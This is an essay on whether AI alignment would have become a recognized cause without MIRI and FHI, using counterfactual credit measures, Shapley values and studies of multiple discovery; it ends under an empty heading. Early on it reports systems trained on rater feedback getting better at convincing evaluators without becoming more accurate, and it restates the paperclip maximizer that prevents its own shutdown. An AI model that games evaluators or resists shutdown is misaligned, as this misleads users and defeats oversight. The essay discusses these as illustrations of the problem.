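# Would AI alignment have become a recognized cause without the Future of Humanity Institute or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute?

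## What are MIRI, FHI and AI alignment, and what would count as a "recognized cause"?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend, especially when the systems are more capable than people. For most of the history of computing, almost nobody worked on it. Now AI companies employ researchers to work on it, and foundations and governments fund it. Two small organizations often get credit for the change: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that closed in 2024. Whether they deserve it depends on what would have happened if they had never existed. The cause might never have arisen, or it might have arisen some years later, or at about the same time but centred on different people, methods and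 fears. People who argue about the credit often fail to distinguish these possibilities.

### AI alignment

Definitions of alignment differ mainly over whose intentions count. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which could be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also leave the choice to context, so the intentions may be those of developers, users, a community or society.

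Ordinary chatbots already have the problem. A company wants its chatbot to give correct answers, so it asks people to rate the answers and trains the system to earn high ratings. But raters can only reward answers that seem correct to them. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, this kind of feedback unintentionally made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. The damage is usually modest, since somebody can notice the fault and retrain the system.

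The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the standard example for a highly capable system in 2003. Suppose a machine far more capable than any person has only one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. Turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory would serve that goal. Stopping anyone from switching the machine off would also serve it, because the machine can't make paperclips while it is off. Capping the goal does not obviously help. Burden et al. describe a version in which the machine must make one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be quite certain of its count, so each recount slightly raises the probability of success, and the best plan is to convert the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

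In both stories, the stated goal is a poor proxy for the intended one, but the stories differ in whether anyone can correct the mistake afterwards. Unlike the chatbot story, the paperclip story assumes that a very capable system would strictly maximize some quantity. Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not obviously behave that way, and they leave open whether a superintelligent machine would.

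### The two institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. At first, the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because, as MIRI later explained, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI dates its turn towards alignment to around 2003.

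MIRI's records suggest that it gave up its aim of building AI only gradually. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a dated compilation of those records, the institute's tax filings up to 2006 gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for a system that is benevolent and does humanity good on the whole. In 2008 the institute made a grant that helped to start OpenCog, a project to build general AI. Even its 2013 mission statement, which put a "positive impact" first, kept open the option of building such a system "as necessary". Burden et al. say it is unclear when the change happened. Most likely, the worry about AI dates from the institute's first three years and the ambition to build it faded over about ten, so MIRI has probably not spent its whole quarter of a century solely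 on warning about AI.

It was also small. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to a total of $100,000. Soares (2015), then executive director, announced that a summer drive had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, making it MIRI's largest fundraiser to that point. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and supported LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical research, and since 2023 it has mostly campaigned for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a gift of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

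Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, the benefactor of the Oxford Martin School. It was planned to last three years and to study large questions about humanity's future that ordinary academic funders would not support. Sandberg (2024) wrote an insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he calls neither unbiased nor complete. In the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. They discussed AI among other dangers, but it became a main subject of research only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential). The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical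 AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Shortly before the pandemic it had about 40 staff. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

MIRI, founded in 2000, and FHI, founded in 2005, both made AI alignment their main work some years later, so they had focused on it for less time than their founding dates suggest.

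### Five steps to a recognized cause

A recognized cause is a problem with a name, dedicated organizations, regular funding and acceptance by established researchers as worth working on. Problems do not acquire all of this at once, and it helps to break the process into steps:

1. The idea is in print.
2. The problem has a name and a research agenda.
3. Organizations work on it, and money reaches them regularly.
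4. Established AI researchers and laboratories accept it.
5. Governments and the public treat it as a live issue.

By this definition, a problem becomes a recognized cause at the fourth step. At the fifth, it moves from the research world into politics.

The idea of AI alignment was in print by the 1960s. Bengio and colleagues trace concern about losing control of machines to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, and the writers Vernor Vinge and Bill Joy restated such fears in 1993 and 2000. The name took longer. Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but by MIRI's own account the word "alignment" came into use more than a decade after the institute took up the problem. A research agenda that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work from came later still, and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a reasonable marker for it.

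The date of the third step depends on how strictly "regularly" is read. An organization existed from 2000, but it relied on a few donors, and funding became steady only between 2015 and 2017. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, made the subject a focus area in 2016 and the next year gave $30 million to the AI company OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. Established researchers began to accept the subject at about the same time, with a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter in 2015. Their acceptance was hard to deny by 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and public figures, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries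 signed a declaration. Britain and the United States also each set up an AI safety institute that year.

These dates are rough, and the steps overlap. About 35 years passed between Good's 1965 paper and the first organization, about 15 more before funding became steady, and then only six to eight before governments got involved. If MIRI and FHI made a large difference, they most likely made it in the 15 or so years between the first organization and steady funding. They can't be credited with introducing the idea, since others had published it before either existed.

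By 2026 the last step had clearly been taken. In February the UK government announced that more than £27 million was available for what it called alignment research, and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The deputy prime minister and the minister for AI made the announcement, which the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published as *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and an Australian government department among the other backers. In the same month the *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, gave a full section to loss of control and to misaligned systems as a cause of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on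 Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement issued in July, includes loss-of-control risk assessment among its research topics.

But governments have recognized a more modest cause than the one MIRI has in mind. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology describes alignment as steering advanced systems to act reliably as intended, and justifies it by citing public trust, faster medical scans and new jobs as well as global safety. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction plausible while others consider the catastrophic scenarios implausible. MIRI holds that extinction is the default outcome and that development should stop. All three are discussing AI alignment, and it is quite possible that the two institutions mattered a great deal for one version of the cause and very little for another.

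### Three imagined worlds

Asking what the institutions contributed means comparing the actual history with three alternative histories in which they are missing.

In a world without MIRI, Yudkowsky and the Atkinses never set up their institute in July 2000, and Oxford still opens FHI five years later. In a world without FHI, MIRI carries on in California and James Martin's money goes to something else. That takes only a small change to events. Sandberg finds it surprising that FHI ever started, because academic funders like subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI's had none of these. We also need a world without either, because in the first two the surviving institution might have made up for the missing one, and each could then look dispensable even if the pair was not. In all three worlds, everything else happens as it did until the missing institutions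 make a difference, so computers still get faster and neural networks still begin to improve rapidly in 2012.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom are alive and keep writing in all three worlds. Removing an institution is a much smaller change than removing its founder. Bostrom's case is clearer. His paper on existential risks appeared in 2002 and the paperclip example in 2003, and the Future of Humanity Institute labels the 2002 paper "pre-FHI" in its list of key publications. Without an institute, he would presumably have kept producing papers like these, but he would have had a harder time gathering colleagues. FHI paid Armstrong and Dewey salaries, the conferences needed a host, and Sandberg says one of the institute's main services was giving scattered researchers a stable place to work and visit.

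Yudkowsky is harder to separate from MIRI. He too had published beforehand, including an essay on the singularity in 1996, a design for a superhuman AI in 1998, and "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000. But he wrote these when he wanted to speed up the creation of such machines. He changed his mind after MIRI was founded, while working out how to make its planned AI friendly. He might have done so without MIRI, since the mailing lists where he argued about superintelligence already existed and could have continued without it. But being employed to design a safe superhuman AI is an unusually direct way to discover that one does not know how, and if he had worked as a programmer instead, he might have kept his earlier opinion for longer. Removing MIRI therefore puts some of the ideas at risk as well as the staff and money, which is less true of removing FHI.

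### Why the answer matters

The question matters because it bears on whether small groups that look for overlooked problems are worth funding. FHI cost the Martin School £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. One British programme now has £27 million to spend on the field, so FHI's money was very well spent if it brought the field forward by even a few years. It achieved much less, mainly some interesting philosophy, if AI researchers would have reached the same concerns just as soon without it. Donors face the same choice today. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), for example, sets out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million to $5.1 million for a research group of about 13 to 16 people.

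One success would not settle the question for funders. Sandberg likens FHI to a greenhouse that took in neglected topics early, showed that progress on them was possible, and passed them on once they could survive outside. Not all of the topics did well. FHI spent its first years largely on human enhancement, but by about 2010 it had moved most of its effort elsewhere because it judged the field's likely impact minor by comparison. Its work on copying human brains into computers founded a specialty that remains small. A funder in 2005 would have been paying for all of this work, with no way of knowing that AI would be the topic that succeeded.

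## How can credit for starting a cause be measured?

The simplest measure of credit based on the three imagined worlds is but-for credit, the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome with one contributor removed. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) expresses it as the value of the world minus the value of the world without the agent. If AI alignment became a recognized cause in 2015, and would have become one in 2018 without FHI, FHI's but-for credit is three years.

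A contributor's but-for credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. This measure works well for a single contributor, but when several share a result, their credits can add up to zero or to several times the value of the whole result.

### Credits that don't add up

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Either shot alone would have been fatal, so the victim would have died even if one of them had held fire, and neither has any but-for responsibility for the death. This is called overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough alone. Good results can also be overdetermined. Sempere's example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either man had not invented it, the world would still have had calculus from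 the other, so each man's but-for credit is zero and nobody gets any credit for calculus.

Parfit's remedy is to look at sets of acts. The two gunmen act wrongly because together they kill the victim. For Parfit, the responsible group is the smallest one such that the victim would have escaped harm if all its members had acted differently. Without the word "smallest", the group could include bystanders such as Fred Astaire, since the victim would also have lived if he and both gunmen had acted differently. The same remedy applies to MIRI and FHI in the third imagined world, which has neither.

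Even this doesn't settle every case. In another of Parfit's examples, five people stand on a platform to lift a hundred miners out of a flooding shaft, though four would have been enough. Any two of the five could have made the rescue fail by staying away, so there is no single smallest group. The same problem would arise if MIRI, FHI and a third organization had all worked on AI alignment and any two of them would have been enough to make it a recognized cause.

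But-for credit can also be too high. Suppose a rescue needs four people and only four are available. If any of them stays away, all one hundred victims die. Each rescuer gets but-for credit for a hundred lives, which adds up to four hundred when only a hundred people were saved. Parfit sees no objection to this, because each rescuer did save a hundred people, with the help of the others. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives a more everyday example, in which a debater wins by two judges' votes to one, and the debater and both of those judges are each responsible for the whole victory.

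But-for credits cause problems when somebody adds them up or uses them to decide payments. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a group that earns one unit if everybody takes part and nothing otherwise. Each member's contribution is the full unit, so the group doesn't earn enough to pay every member that amount. Similarly, a foundation that added up the but-for credits of all its grants could count one success several times.

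### Counting years

These puzzles mostly concern whether something happened, but for ideas it is often more useful to ask when. Acceleration is the number of years by which a contributor brought forward something that would have happened anyway.

In *Causation As Influence* (2000), the philosopher David Lewis came to a similar view about causes in general. He considers the complaint that, since everyone is mortal, there is no such thing as a cause of death. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him. But he would have died at another time and in another way, and that is enough to make the hanging a cause. In Lewis's other main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's gets there first, but Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later. If we looked only at whether the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw,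 we would conclude that she had no part in breaking it.

L. A. Paul proposed in 1998 that one event is a cause of another if, without the first, the second would have happened later or not at all. Lewis extends this to events that delay a result or change how it happens. An effect can thus depend on a cause for whether, when and how it happens. MIRI might have made no difference to whether AI alignment became a recognized cause, but shifted the date by a few years and greatly affected how it happened.

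Lewis also saw that this test counts too many things as causes. A poison works more slowly on a full stomach, so the victim's dinner affects the exact time of death and would count as a cause of it. By the same reasoning, anyone who forwarded an essay about AI would count as a cause of the field for changing its timing by a few minutes. Lewis's answer is to compare the sizes of the effects, since we normally ignore negligible ones. Suzy's throw, for example, made much more difference to the shattering than Billy's did. By this standard, speeding up the field by three years would count for a great deal, but three weeks would be negligible.

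The full theory also considers changes to the cause other than its removal. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, describes Lewis's "influence" as a pattern of dependences between many altered versions of the cause and of the effect. Jovanovic criticizes influence as a theory of what causation is, but it is still useful for asking historical questions, such as what would have happened if FHI had opened in 2010 or if MIRI had kept trying to build AI.

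Years of acceleration are a good measure of credit for an idea because if one person misses it, someone else can still find it later. I. J. Good was writing about superintelligent machines in 1965, and it is hard to believe that nobody would ever have taken up the worry again as machines improved. Asking only whether the cause would have arisen therefore tends to produce the answer "yes, eventually", which doesn't distinguish a delay of six months from one of thirty years. Counting years also allows a separate estimate for each step. For example, an institution could have helped the cause get its name ten years sooner and its funding two years sooner.

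Measuring credit in years of delay also has weaknesses. Three extra years of research may have been worth less before there were capable systems to study than afterwards. The delay also has no limit if the cause would never have arisen, and one solution is to cap it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without some institution there was a 90 percent chance of a four-year delay and a 10 percent chance that the cause would never have arisen, which counts as 25 years. The average delay is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 25, or 6.1 years, of which 2.5 come from the unlikely case. Two people who agree about the most likely history can therefore disagree about the average if they give different odds that the cause would never have arisen.

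### The Shapley value

Acceleration gives the result a size but leaves open how to divide it when two institutions produced it together. The best-known rule for doing so comes from game theory. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* credits it to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley. The Shapley value of contributor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here n is the number of contributors, S is any group that includes i, s is the size of that group, and v(S) is what the group would have achieved by itself. The sum runs over every such group. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of the n! possible arrival orders in which i arrives just after the other members of S and before everybody else. The second bracket is what i adds to the others in the group. The result is the average amount by which the total rises when i joins, taken over every order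 in which the contributors could join one at a time.

Averaging over the possible orders keeps a contributor's credit from depending on when it joined. Sempere gives the example of a government that builds vaccination clinics and a charity that reminds people to use them. The charity seems to deserve all the credit for the extra vaccinations if the clinics came first, but the government seems to deserve it all if the charity was ready first and had nothing to remind people about. Each one's Shapley value is the same in both cases. Shapley's rule is also the only one that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total, contributors who play the same part must get the same credit, and someone who never adds anything must get none. If two results are combined, each contributor's credit must be the sum of their credits for the two.

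MIRI and FHI can be added in only two orders, each with a weight of one half, so each institution's Shapley value is the average of what it would have achieved alone and what it adds to the other. The table below shows two cases, using **invented numbers** for how many years earlier AI alignment would have been recognized than in a world with neither institution.

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
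| FHI alone | 6 | 2 |
| MIRI alone | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |
| But-for credit of FHI | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| But-for credit of MIRI | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Sum of but-for credits | 5 | 13 |
| Shapley value of FHI | (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5 | (2 + 7) / 2 = 4.5 |
| Shapley value of MIRI | (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 | (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 |

The institutions are substitutes if either could have done most of the work without the other, and complements if neither would have achieved much alone. Their but-for credits are very different in the two cases and don't add up to the total of eight in either. Their Shapley values always add up to eight, but are the same in both cases.

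With two contributors, FHI's Shapley value is half of the joint result plus half of the difference between the two solo results. The solo results affect it only through that difference, which is one year in both columns. Raising both solo results by the same amount therefore makes each institution more replaceable without changing either Shapley value.

A committee dividing a prize could fairly give FHI 4.5 parts and MIRI 3.5 in either case. But a donor deciding whether FHI should exist alongside MIRI needs to know whether FHI's absence would delay the cause by three years or seven. The Shapley value is the same in both cases, so it can't show how replaceable FHI was.

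The result also depends on who is on the list. In a hypothetical example from Sempere, a government runs a vaccination programme and a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 more vaccinations. If the government and the charity split the credit, the charity's share is 250,000. If the government is counted as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000. A list for AI alignment could contain only MIRI and FHI, or it could also include Peter Thiel, James Martin, the early writers and the engineers whose progress made the danger believable. As long as they were all necessary, each added name would shrink the two institutions' shares, even though the history would be the same.

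### The dispute among effective altruists

Much of the argument about these measures has taken place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Sempere argued in a 2019 post that people who pursue but-for credit can end up doing less good. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Together they can pay for a project worth 15 units of good, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. Both are necessary for the joint project, so each can claim all 15 units, which is more than the 10 from a separate project. If they choose the joint project for that reason, they produce 15 units of good instead of 20. Their Shapley values for the joint project are only 7.5 each, so they would choose the separate projects if they compared Shapley values.

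*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Others disputed this. One reader, replying to Sempere, changed the example slightly so that Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project. Alice can then add 15 units of value by completing it or 10 by acting alone. If she simply compares Shapley values, 7.5 against 10, she will act alone, and the world will be worse off.

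Parfit had made much the same point 35 years earlier against what he called the Share-of-the-Total View. In his example, four people are about to rescue a hundred miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. If she joins, her share of the hundred lives is twenty, which is more than ten. But the miners will survive without her, so if she joins, ten people die whom she could have saved. Parfit concluded that people should do whatever results in the most lives saved. That amounts to using but-for credit to decide what to do, while also considering sets of acts when results are overdetermined or people need to coordinate.

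Another critic imagines a donor with $5,000 choosing between two charities. The first would save three lives but is 99.9 percent certain to get the money from somebody else. The second would save one life and has no other donor. Splitting the credit equally gives the donor 1.5 lives for funding the first charity, which makes it look better than the second. But a gift to the first charity saves only 0.003 lives in expectation.

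Defenders of the Shapley value replied that these calculations misuse it. If Bob's payment is final, it should be treated as a given, and only Alice still has a decision to make. With a single contributor, the Shapley value equals but-for credit. Another reply was that large donors' payments are seldom final, because these donors give every year and watch what others fund. If one donor always leaves the popular charity to others, the others will adjust.

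Critics of the Shapley value seem to be right about what to do when everyone else's choice is settled, and the best replies concede this. Its defenders have a better case about praise, prizes and contributors' habit of each claiming full credit for a shared success. In the case of MIRI and FHI, everyone's choices up to now are settled, and whether the cause would have arisen without them is a but-for question. The Shapley value would instead help with questions such as how to divide a retrospective prize between them.

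### Being the cause and being needed

An institution can cause something that would have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, start with a legal example in which two fires are advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down, but fire B would certainly have done so if A had not. Most people, and many juries, would still call fire A the actual cause.

Their definition explains that verdict. An event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on it under some possible contingency, provided that the contingency doesn't interfere with the process by which the event actually worked. Suppose firefighters had reached the house after fire A but before fire B. The house would then have survived without fire A, so fire A counts as a cause. The house's burning would also depend on fire B if fire A had never started, but the definition rules out that contingency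 because it interferes with what actually happened to the house.

Perhaps MIRI persuaded the people who built the field of AI alignment, while a group of university researchers was two years behind and heading for the same conclusion. In that case, MIRI caused the field to exist, but the field would have existed without it. People who argue about the credit often assert one of these claims as though it refuted the other.

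Any such verdict also depends on which events one chooses to include in the model. Halpern and Pearl regard this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that it makes judgments of actual causation subjective. A model of AI alignment that leaves out progress in machine learning will make the two institutions look indispensable, because it includes nothing else that could have made alignment a recognized cause.

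*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) turns this yes-or-no notion into a matter of degree. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is zero and each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

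Unlike the Shapley value, this measure can distinguish between the two columns of the table. If the outcome is defined as recognition at least five years early, substitutes each have a responsibility of 1/2, because either would have been enough, and complements each have a responsibility of 1, because both were necessary. But raising the cutoff to six years, with the same invented numbers, changes the result for substitutes. FHI alone would still have been enough and MIRI alone would not, so FHI's responsibility rises to 1 and MIRI's falls to 0. This sensitivity to the cutoff is a good reason to measure credit in years instead.

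Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what people could have known when they acted. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. Only that marksman is responsible for the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Praise should work the same way. James Martin could not have known which of FHI's subjects would succeed, so he may deserve less praise for foresight about AI than the outcome suggests, and more for backing a group that looked for neglected subjects.

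### Evidence about histories that never happened

All these measures need figures for what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Political scientists have the same problem when they ask what would have happened if Stalin had lost power. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes criteria for judging how plausible such claims are. The most useful criterion here is that the imagined history should differ from the real one as little as possible.

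The rule has a counterpart in the logic of such claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis's account makes "if FHI had not existed, the cause would have come later" true if some world without FHI in which the cause came later is more like the real world than any world without FHI in which it was not delayed. Halpern and Pearl do something similar with equations, replacing the one for the thing they want to change, keeping the others, and working out what follows. The rule limits only the initial change, so small changes can still have large consequences.

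How much credit an institution gets depends largely on why we imagine it missing. In the world without FHI imagined earlier, only James Martin's choice of project has to change. If FHI is missing because no university would tolerate research on such strange subjects, then Bostrom's career and other academics' willingness to discuss AI probably change too. The delay would be longer in that world, but FHI's absence would explain only part of it, so the smaller change is a fairer test.

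Some scholars find criteria like Tetlock and Belkin's too restrictive. Others object, more basically, that writers of counterfactual history choose the turning points that suit their own views. That objection applies with some force here, since many of the people who know this history best worked for one of the institutions, gave it money or fell out with it. The rule doesn't remove their bias, but it does require them to say exactly what they have changed. It also helps less with events long after the change. One can say with some confidence what Bostrom would have done in 2006 without an institute, but any guess about 2023 rests on a long chain of earlier guesses.

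When it is hard to judge what would have happened otherwise, records of what did happen can help. Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single historical case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation would have left. The claim might be, for example, that MIRI's writing led a certain donor to start funding AI alignment. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for such claims, which differ in what a pass or a failure would prove.

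A **straw in the wind** is evidence that makes the claim slightly more or less likely but doesn't settle it. An example would be the donor having once attended a Singularity Summit, since many people attended and never gave to the cause.

A **hoop test** is one that the claim must pass to remain possible. The donor must have come across MIRI's ideas, directly or through somebody else, before deciding to fund the subject. Dated letters showing that the decision came first would rule the claim out. If the contact came first, the claim remains possible, but so do rival explanations, because the donor may have read Good or Bostrom as well.

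A **smoking gun** is evidence that would strongly support the claim, such as a memo from the time of the first grant in which the donor named one of MIRI's essays as the reason for giving. Most donors never write such a memo, even when the claim is true, so its absence proves little.

A **doubly decisive** test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Dated notes might provide such a test if they showed that the donor knew the older warnings, followed progress in AI and had turned the subject down, then changed course after reading the essay, with no other news in between. BetterEvaluation, a resource for people who evaluate programmes, says that evidence this good is rarely available. Collier suggests combining several weaker tests, as Sherlock Holmes does when he clears the human suspects one by one until the horse is the only suspect left.

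Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, notes that the tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, in which evidence supports one explanation over another to the degree that it is more likely under the first. In an invented example, the odds are even at the start that MIRI's writing made the difference, and a memo like the one above would exist in 20 percent of cases if it did and in 1 percent if it didn't. Finding the memo would raise the probability from 50 to about 95 percent, while failing to find it would lower it only to about 45 percent. Earlier contact with MIRI's ideas might instead be 99 percent likely if the claim is true and 50 percent likely if it is false. From the same even odds, finding such contact would raise the probability to about 66 percent, and showing that there was none would cut it to about 2 percent.

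The labels are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. The political scientist James Mahoney points out that if there is real doubt about a hoop or smoking-gun test, it becomes a straw-in-the-wind test, which provides only weak evidence. A donor who says in a 2020 interview that a 2008 essay changed everything may be right, but people remember their own histories as neater than they were, and by 2020 it had become respectable to have worried early. A letter from 2008 saying the same thing would be much stronger evidence.

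Even conclusive evidence that MIRI and FHI made AI alignment a cause would not show whether others would have done so without them. If it would have become a cause at about the same time anyway, there should have been people whom neither institution had reached but who were developing the same concern. They might have left unpublished drafts, rejected grant proposals, or plans for an institute that they dropped because Oxford already had one. If a thorough search found no such traces, that would count heavily against the view that the institutions were replaceable. The search is harder for later years, because as the two institutions spread their ideas, fewer people remained who could have reached the same concern independently.

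## How often does someone else make the discovery anyway?

Other discoveries give some indication of how likely it is that someone else would have done the work of MIRI and FHI. Most of the research concerns multiple discovery, in which two or more people reach the same idea independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone within hours of each other. If such cases are typical, removing one discoverer would usually delay the discovery very little.

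### Counting multiples

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list, drawn from histories of science and technology, of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It includes sunspots, which four astronomers observed in 1611, and the conservation of energy, which five physicists arrived at in the 1840s. Ogburn concluded that inventions depend heavily on the knowledge and tools already available. Once boats and steam engines existed, for example, somebody was very likely to combine them. He was less sure about the wheel, which probably had only one origin.

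The sociologist Robert Merton made a stronger claim in a 1961 paper, "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery". He thought multiples were the normal case, though most people treated them as curiosities. Discoveries made only once were "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. Merton had examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had between five and nine. Many apparent singletons could have become multiples too, because researchers usually drop a problem when somebody else publishes a solution. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton also drew on scientists' anxiety about priority, since they would have little reason to hurry if they didn't expect a rival to make the same discovery.

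Merton thought that great scientists did make a difference. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, but it took about 30 other scientists to make the same discoveries between them. On this view, a genius can be replaced, but only by many other scientists, who may take longer to make the same discoveries.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many people must work on it before a solution becomes likely. If a funder cuts the number of people working on a problem to one or two, the discovery may no longer be inevitable, at least for some time. A published idea can also go unnoticed until somebody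 finds it again, as happened to Gregor Mendel's work on heredity between 1865 and 1900 and, for about thirty years, to I. J. Good's 1970 proposal for work on the dangers of very intelligent machines.

The lists have two serious weaknesses. The first is that they are loose about which discoveries count as the same. INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics harshly criticized the 1922 list for this. The list's entry for the flying machine names both the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley, whose full-sized aircraft crashed into the Potomac. Ogburn and Thomas also listed both Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace for explaining the origin of the solar system, though they admitted that Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail. Whether other people arrived at AI alignment independently also depends on how the idea is described. Many people independently worried that intelligent machines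 might escape human control, but far fewer proposed a research programme on how to give such machines safe goals.

The other weakness is selection. Anyone who searches the histories of famous discoveries for multiples will find some, but this doesn't show how common they are. Ogburn replied that a list of singletons would prove little, since nobody needs to invent a well-known thing twice. That is fair, but it makes the claim of inevitability very hard to refute.

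### What chance alone would produce

Multiples could also arise without any discovery being inevitable. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making a particular discovery, and that the average number who succeed is μ. The probability that exactly k people succeed then roughly follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

In this model the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, so Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets imply a μ of about 0.85. With that value, about 21 percent of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, 36 percent have one, and 43 percent are, by chance, never made.

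*Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of the psychologist Simonton's own papers, describes a 1978 study in which the Poisson model accounted for almost all the variation in the number of discoverers in both Merton's data and the 1922 list. The model also implied so many complete failures that scientific progress must be largely indeterminate. A 1979 follow-up used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: genius, the spirit of the times, and chance. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times.

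However, the model predicts too few discoveries made by many people. Merton's collection had eight cases with six discoverers, while the model predicts about 0.3 for a collection that size. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same pattern in Merton's collection, in a larger one of 1,434 multiples that Simonton had assembled, and in 880 cases from a database of protein structures. They also looked for multiples among 12,564 influential papers, counting papers as multiples if they had displaced the same earlier work. Again, a few ideas had far more discoverers than expected if every idea had the same chance of being discovered. The most natural explanation is that some ideas attract many researchers and others almost none, so an average rate is a poor guide to any particular idea.

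Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They studied breakthroughs that somebody had made, so they can't tell how many were never made. They also match discoveries loosely. For example, they pair Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on DNA with that of James Watson and Francis Crick, who had used Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that one missing citation can move a paper from the bottom of the displacement measure to the top, and that the measure can hide simultaneous discoveries when one of the papers cites the other.

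### How often researchers get scooped

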